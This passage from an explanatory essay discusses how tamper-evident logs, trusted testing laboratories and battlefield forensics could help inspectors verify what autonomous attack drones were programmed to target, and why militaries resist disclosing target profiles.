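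Sealed records would help with that. Each weapon could log every change to its software and target profile, along with any operator's approval of a strike, in a form that users cannot alter without being detected. Inspectors could then see whether someone had added people to the profile for a week and then removed them. Logs would also help establish who chose the target in a particular attack, which video from outside the drone cannot do. But an attack drone usually destroys itself, so its log would survive only if the drone had already sent a copy back, and heavy jamming could prevent that.

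Armies have a legitimate reason to resist such checks, because an enemy who learned a weapon's target profile would know what it looks for and could hide from it. Türkiye has stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A laboratory that both sides trusted could test the software in secret and give inspectors only the result and the fingerprint, but rival powers would first have to agree on who runs it.

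In wartime, the other side's investigators may be the only inspectors available. Ukrainian investigators were able to examine the object-recognition software from the Russian drone that killed three people in August 2026 because it was unencrypted. If it had been encrypted, they might have recovered the computer but been unable to read its target profile.
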